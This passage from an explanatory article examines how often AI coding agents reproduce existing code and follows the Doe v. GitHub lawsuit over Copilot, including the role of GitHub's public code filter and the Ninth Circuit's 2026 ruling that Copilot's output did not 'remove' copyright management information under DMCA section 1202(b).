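Twelve tokens is little more than a line of code, so some overlap is inevitable when two programs do the same job. But all the models worked from the same specifications, and most had less than 34% overlap on every task, so common idioms can hardly explain overlaps above 75%. Copying didn't reliably help the models solve tasks. Fable 5 solved about the same share of tasks whether or not its code overlapped heavily with the original, while the two Opus models did 5 to 10 percentage points better on the tasks with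 heavy overlap.

Ding and colleagues chose established projects, half of them with more than 750 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), and asked for programs that already existed. Programmers who want something new should see less copying. Even so, the results show that the old figure of 1% is a poor guide to copying by agents that build programs from scratch.

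## Doe v. GitHub and the filter's part in it

The programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California on November 3, 2022, under the names J. Doe 1 and J. Doe 2. Butterick was among their lawyers, and three more Does joined the suit later. The plaintiffs proposed a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, here other programmers with open-source code on GitHub.

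The complaint contained a dozen claims but none for copyright infringement. US authors normally have to register a copyright before they can sue for infringement, which few open-source programmers do, and the companies would have answered that any copying was fair use. The programmers relied mainly on section 1202 of the DMCA, which protects copyright management information (CMI) and carries minimum damages of $2,500 per violation. They guessed that each of 1.2 million Copilot users had received one unlawful suggestion, though nobody had measured how many suggestions broke the law. They counted three violations per suggestion, for the missing author's name, copyright notice and license terms, which brought the total to $9 billion.

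### The 1% figure and the right to sue

Anyone who sues in a US federal court needs standing, which means an actual injury or a substantial risk of one. The programmers' examples of copying, such as an exercise from a JavaScript textbook, included none of their own code. In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar therefore ruled that they could not seek damages for past copying. He allowed them to seek an order against future copying because GitHub had said that about 1% of suggestions matched the training data, which he thought made the risk to their own code substantial enough.

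That was a generous reading of the figure, which covers matches with anyone's code, not just the five plaintiffs'. But Copilot makes a great many suggestions, and judges require less proof at this stage than at trial.

Tigar dismissed many of the other claims, some of them permanently. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists fraud, interference with contracts and claims under two other parts of section 1202 among the dismissed claims. The case went ahead on the claims under section 1202(b) that the companies had removed CMI and distributed copies without it, and on the claim that they had broken the open-source licenses.

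### The Doe 1 example and the identicality requirement

The programmers then amended their complaint to show Copilot reproducing their own code. In one example, they typed 22 lines of a 54-line file of Doe 1's into the editor verbatim, and Copilot returned 18 lines that did not exactly match the original.

Hardly anyone would type 22 lines of Doe 1's file without already having a copy. Long verbatim prompts like this are also the most likely to make Copilot output memorized text. The example is therefore some evidence that Copilot could reproduce Doe 1's code, but little evidence of how often an ordinary user would receive it. Even an exact copy of 18 lines would have been only a third of the file.

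The new examples were enough for Doe 1 and two other plaintiffs to seek damages. But in January 2024, Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claims because the programmers had described Copilot's output as modified versions of their code. He applied the identicality requirement, under which a section 1202(b) claim needs an identical copy with the CMI removed.

The 2020 case *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone & Metal* shows the reasoning behind this rule. A jeweler had engraved its rings with CMI and accused a competitor of selling similar rings without the engraving. The court dismissed the claim because the competitor had not made identical rings and then removed the engraving. The jeweler could still sue for infringement if the competitor had copied its design.

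The rule works less well for text and code. A programmer can paste in a whole file, delete the notice at the top and rename one variable. The programmer has plainly removed the notice, but would escape liability under a strict version of the rule because the copy is no longer identical. Section 1202(b) does not contain the word "identical".

### The filter as evidence

Tigar let the programmers amend their complaint, but they now had to plausibly allege that Copilot would output identical code. In paragraphs 145 to 149 of the second amended complaint, they argued that GitHub would have had no reason to build the public code filter if Copilot never produced matching code. The filter is also optional, so users who do not turn it on can receive identical code. GitHub replied that matches were already rare and that the filter made them even rarer.

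The programmers were right that matches occur, as GitHub had said when it published the 1% figure. GitHub's reply is true but applies only to users who choose Block rather than Allow.

But the programmers had to show that Copilot had copied their own code, and the filter is weak evidence of that because a match may be only a few lines long and does not identify the author. The programmers could have tested for copying by turning the filter off and prompting Copilot with their own files. Their best results were still not exact copies.

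In an earlier version of the complaint, the programmers had criticized the filter for stopping only verbatim excerpts while letting modified copies through. This is a fair criticism, and Tim Davis's experience with his sparse matrix code supports it. Under the identicality requirement, though, modified copies did not count, so the programmers could not sue over the code that the filter was most likely to miss.

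On June 24, 2024, Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claims with prejudice, so the programmers could not amend them again. He wrote that their new allegations "fare no better". According to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*, he agreed with the companies that the programmers had not identified a "single example" of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work.

Tigar based his decision on the difference between what Copilot can do and what it probably does, because a complaint in federal court must contain facts that make the claim plausible, not merely possible. The programmers had also cited the study by Carlini and colleagues, which found that larger models memorize more. Tigar noted the study's observation that Copilot rarely repeats memorized code in ordinary use and does so mostly after long prompts that closely resemble the training data. He concluded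 that the study showed, at most, that a user could in theory prompt Copilot into producing a match.

The remark was weaker evidence than this suggests, because Carlini and colleagues had tested other models and were only describing earlier work on Copilot. GitHub's 2021 trial had also found most of the recitation in nearly empty files, where there is no long prompt. Still, the burden was on the programmers, and neither the study nor the filter provided the identical copy that Tigar required.

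The judge used GitHub's data on two different legal questions. In 2023, the 1% figure was enough to show a substantial risk of future copying, which was all the programmers needed to stay in court. To state a claim under section 1202(b) as he read it, they also needed facts pointing to identical copies without the copyright management information.

### The appeal

On September 27, 2024, Tigar allowed an early appeal on whether section 1202(b) imposes an identicality requirement. An appeal normally has to wait until the trial court has finished the whole case, but a judge can make an exception for an important legal question on which there is real disagreement. District courts had answered this one differently, according to the law firm Venable (2024). Tigar paused the rest of the case while the Ninth Circuit considered the question.

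The programmers argued from the text, context and purpose of the statute that it does not require an identical copy. The companies defended Tigar's ruling but relied more on the word "remove". They argued that section 1202(b) covers the removal of information from copies of a work, and that the lack of identical copies was evidence that no such removal had taken place. They also disputed the programmers' standing.

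Joseph Saveri, Butterick and the programmers' other lawyers answered these arguments in the *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) and denied that their clients were asking for a general right to attribution. Three judges heard the case in San Francisco on February 11, 2026. The reporters Miller and Robertson (2026) described the judges as skeptical in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies face skeptical panel*.

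### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on September 16, 2026. It first rejected the companies' argument on standing, finding that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Writing for the court, Miller cited their allegations that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code and that this possibility "is only increasing as the model scales".

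The programmers lost on the claim that CMI disappears when Copilot produces code, which lawyers in the case called the output theory. Miller concluded that Copilot creates new works that never contained CMI, rather than removing it from copies of existing works. According to the opinion, someone who makes a new work and leaves out the CMI "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything" (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*).

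This moved the dispute away from how closely the output resembles the original. The tech industry group CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting the companies, quotes the court's test in *Doe v. Github* (2026). Plaintiffs must allege that the defendants removed or altered the CMI on copies of existing protected works. Alleging "that a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI" is not enough without facts showing a removal.

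According to CCIA, the court recognized that similarities between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI, and that works only substantially similar to the original do not automatically fall outside section 1202(b). So a programmer who deletes a notice and renames one variable could still be liable. The programmers who sued had argued against a strict identicality requirement. The court's test does not include one, but they lost because they had not shown that CMI was removed.

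Miller's description of how Copilot works does not mention the filter, and the filter would be of little help under his reasoning. It can serve as evidence that matching code sometimes reaches users, but not that anyone removed a notice from that code. A match that gets past the filter is also as much a "new work" in this sense as any other suggestion.

The phrase "new work" is the most debatable part of the ruling. Most programmers would call a long function that Copilot reproduces word for word a copy. Someone who covers the copyright notice on a page before photocopying it also makes a copy that never contained the notice, yet it seems natural to say that this person removed it. The court's answer is easier to defend because Copilot, unlike the person at the photocopier, has no stored original to work from, so there is no notice to cover when it generates the code.

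If anyone removed CMI, then, it probably happened earlier, when the companies prepared the training data. This is the input theory, which the court refused to consider. Vaughan-Nichols quotes the opinion's statement that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the programmers had forfeited the theory by not giving sufficient notice that they wished to pursue it.

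Other plaintiffs can still make the argument. In *The Intercept Media v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in New York let the news organization pursue a claim that OpenAI had removed CMI from its articles while assembling training data. The Intercept had named software that extracts the main text of a web page and leaves out details such as the author and copyright notice.

The same argument could be harder to make about code, where the notice is often a comment inside the file. Many notices evidently stayed in the training data, since the text of the GPL appeared there so often. The plaintiffs would have to find out whether the companies removed others, and whether they did so intentionally.

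### The dispute over a right to attribution

The Authors Guild and three publishers' associations had filed a brief supporting the programmers in April 2025. They opposed the identicality requirement because their members' work is easy to alter. Someone who republishes a news article without the byline can change a sentence, and a chatbot can closely paraphrase a chapter. If small changes were enough to defeat a claim, section 1202(b) would protect authors only from verbatim copying. The court's test partly addresses this objection by letting plaintiffs use a close resemblance as evidence. It helps much less when the copy comes from a language model, because the companies can argue that the model generated something new.

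The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sided with the companies on this point. EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) argued in their brief that the DMCA did not create a new right of attribution. Writing for the EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling as a win for internet users and programmers. He described section 1202 as a narrow provision that the plaintiffs had tried to stretch into a new source of liability.

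The EFF worries that if leaving out a name counted as removing it, AI companies and anyone else who made something similar to an existing work, such as a programmer who rewrote a function from memory, could face damages of $2,500 to $25,000 each time. The court shared this worry and declined to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims".

The EFF has the better argument on the wording of the statute. Congress prohibited removing or altering CMI, and it could have required people to include CMI if it had wanted to. But the authors and publishers have identified a real gap. An author whose code appears in a Copilot suggestion without a notice is in the same position whether someone deleted the notice or the model never produced it. The author could sue for infringement instead, but would face the same problems of registration and fair use.

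Six months before the ruling, Bersh (2026) proposed a compromise in the *Stanford Law Review*. AI companies would be liable under section 1202 only for output that exactly matches the training data, where the removal of CMI is "both clear and technically avoidable". GitHub's filter suggests that a company can avoid many exact matches, so under this proposal, leaving such a filter off would count against a company that had one. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is more favorable to AI companies because, under it, even an exact match is not a violation unless someone removed CMI from an existing copy.

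### What remains of the case

Two breach-of-contract claims over code that the programmers published under open-source licenses are still before Judge Tigar. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on those claims. Duane O'Brien, executive director of the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the court had not decided whether the companies honored the licenses. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, warned that "it's very easy to overread this decision" and pointed out that the generated code may still infringe copyright.

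The contract claims are closer to the original complaint about Copilot, because they concern whether the companies kept to the terms on which people shared their code. They are also worth much less money, because the $9 billion estimate depended on the DMCA's minimum damages and contract law has no equivalent. The programmers would have to show what they lost when Copilot left their names off code they had given away. The companies can also argue that they never needed the licenses, either because their use was fair use or because GitHub's terms of service already gave permission.

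The filter could matter more here than it did under the DMCA. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, the plaintiffs could ask for GitHub's records of how often the filter finds matches and which repositories they come from. The plaintiffs have not yet been able to show that Copilot reproduced their code for other users, and these records might show whether it did.

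Under the usual 90-day limit, they also have until December 15, 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to review the DMCA ruling. A rehearing request in the Ninth Circuit or an extension would move that date.

AI companies are already using the decision in other cases. One day after it came out, Anthropic cited it to another federal judge in California, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and the company says the ruling supports its effort to defeat their DMCA claim. The publishers also accuse Anthropic of direct copyright infringement, which the ruling does not address, over 499 lyrics that they say it copied in training and in the output of its model Claude.
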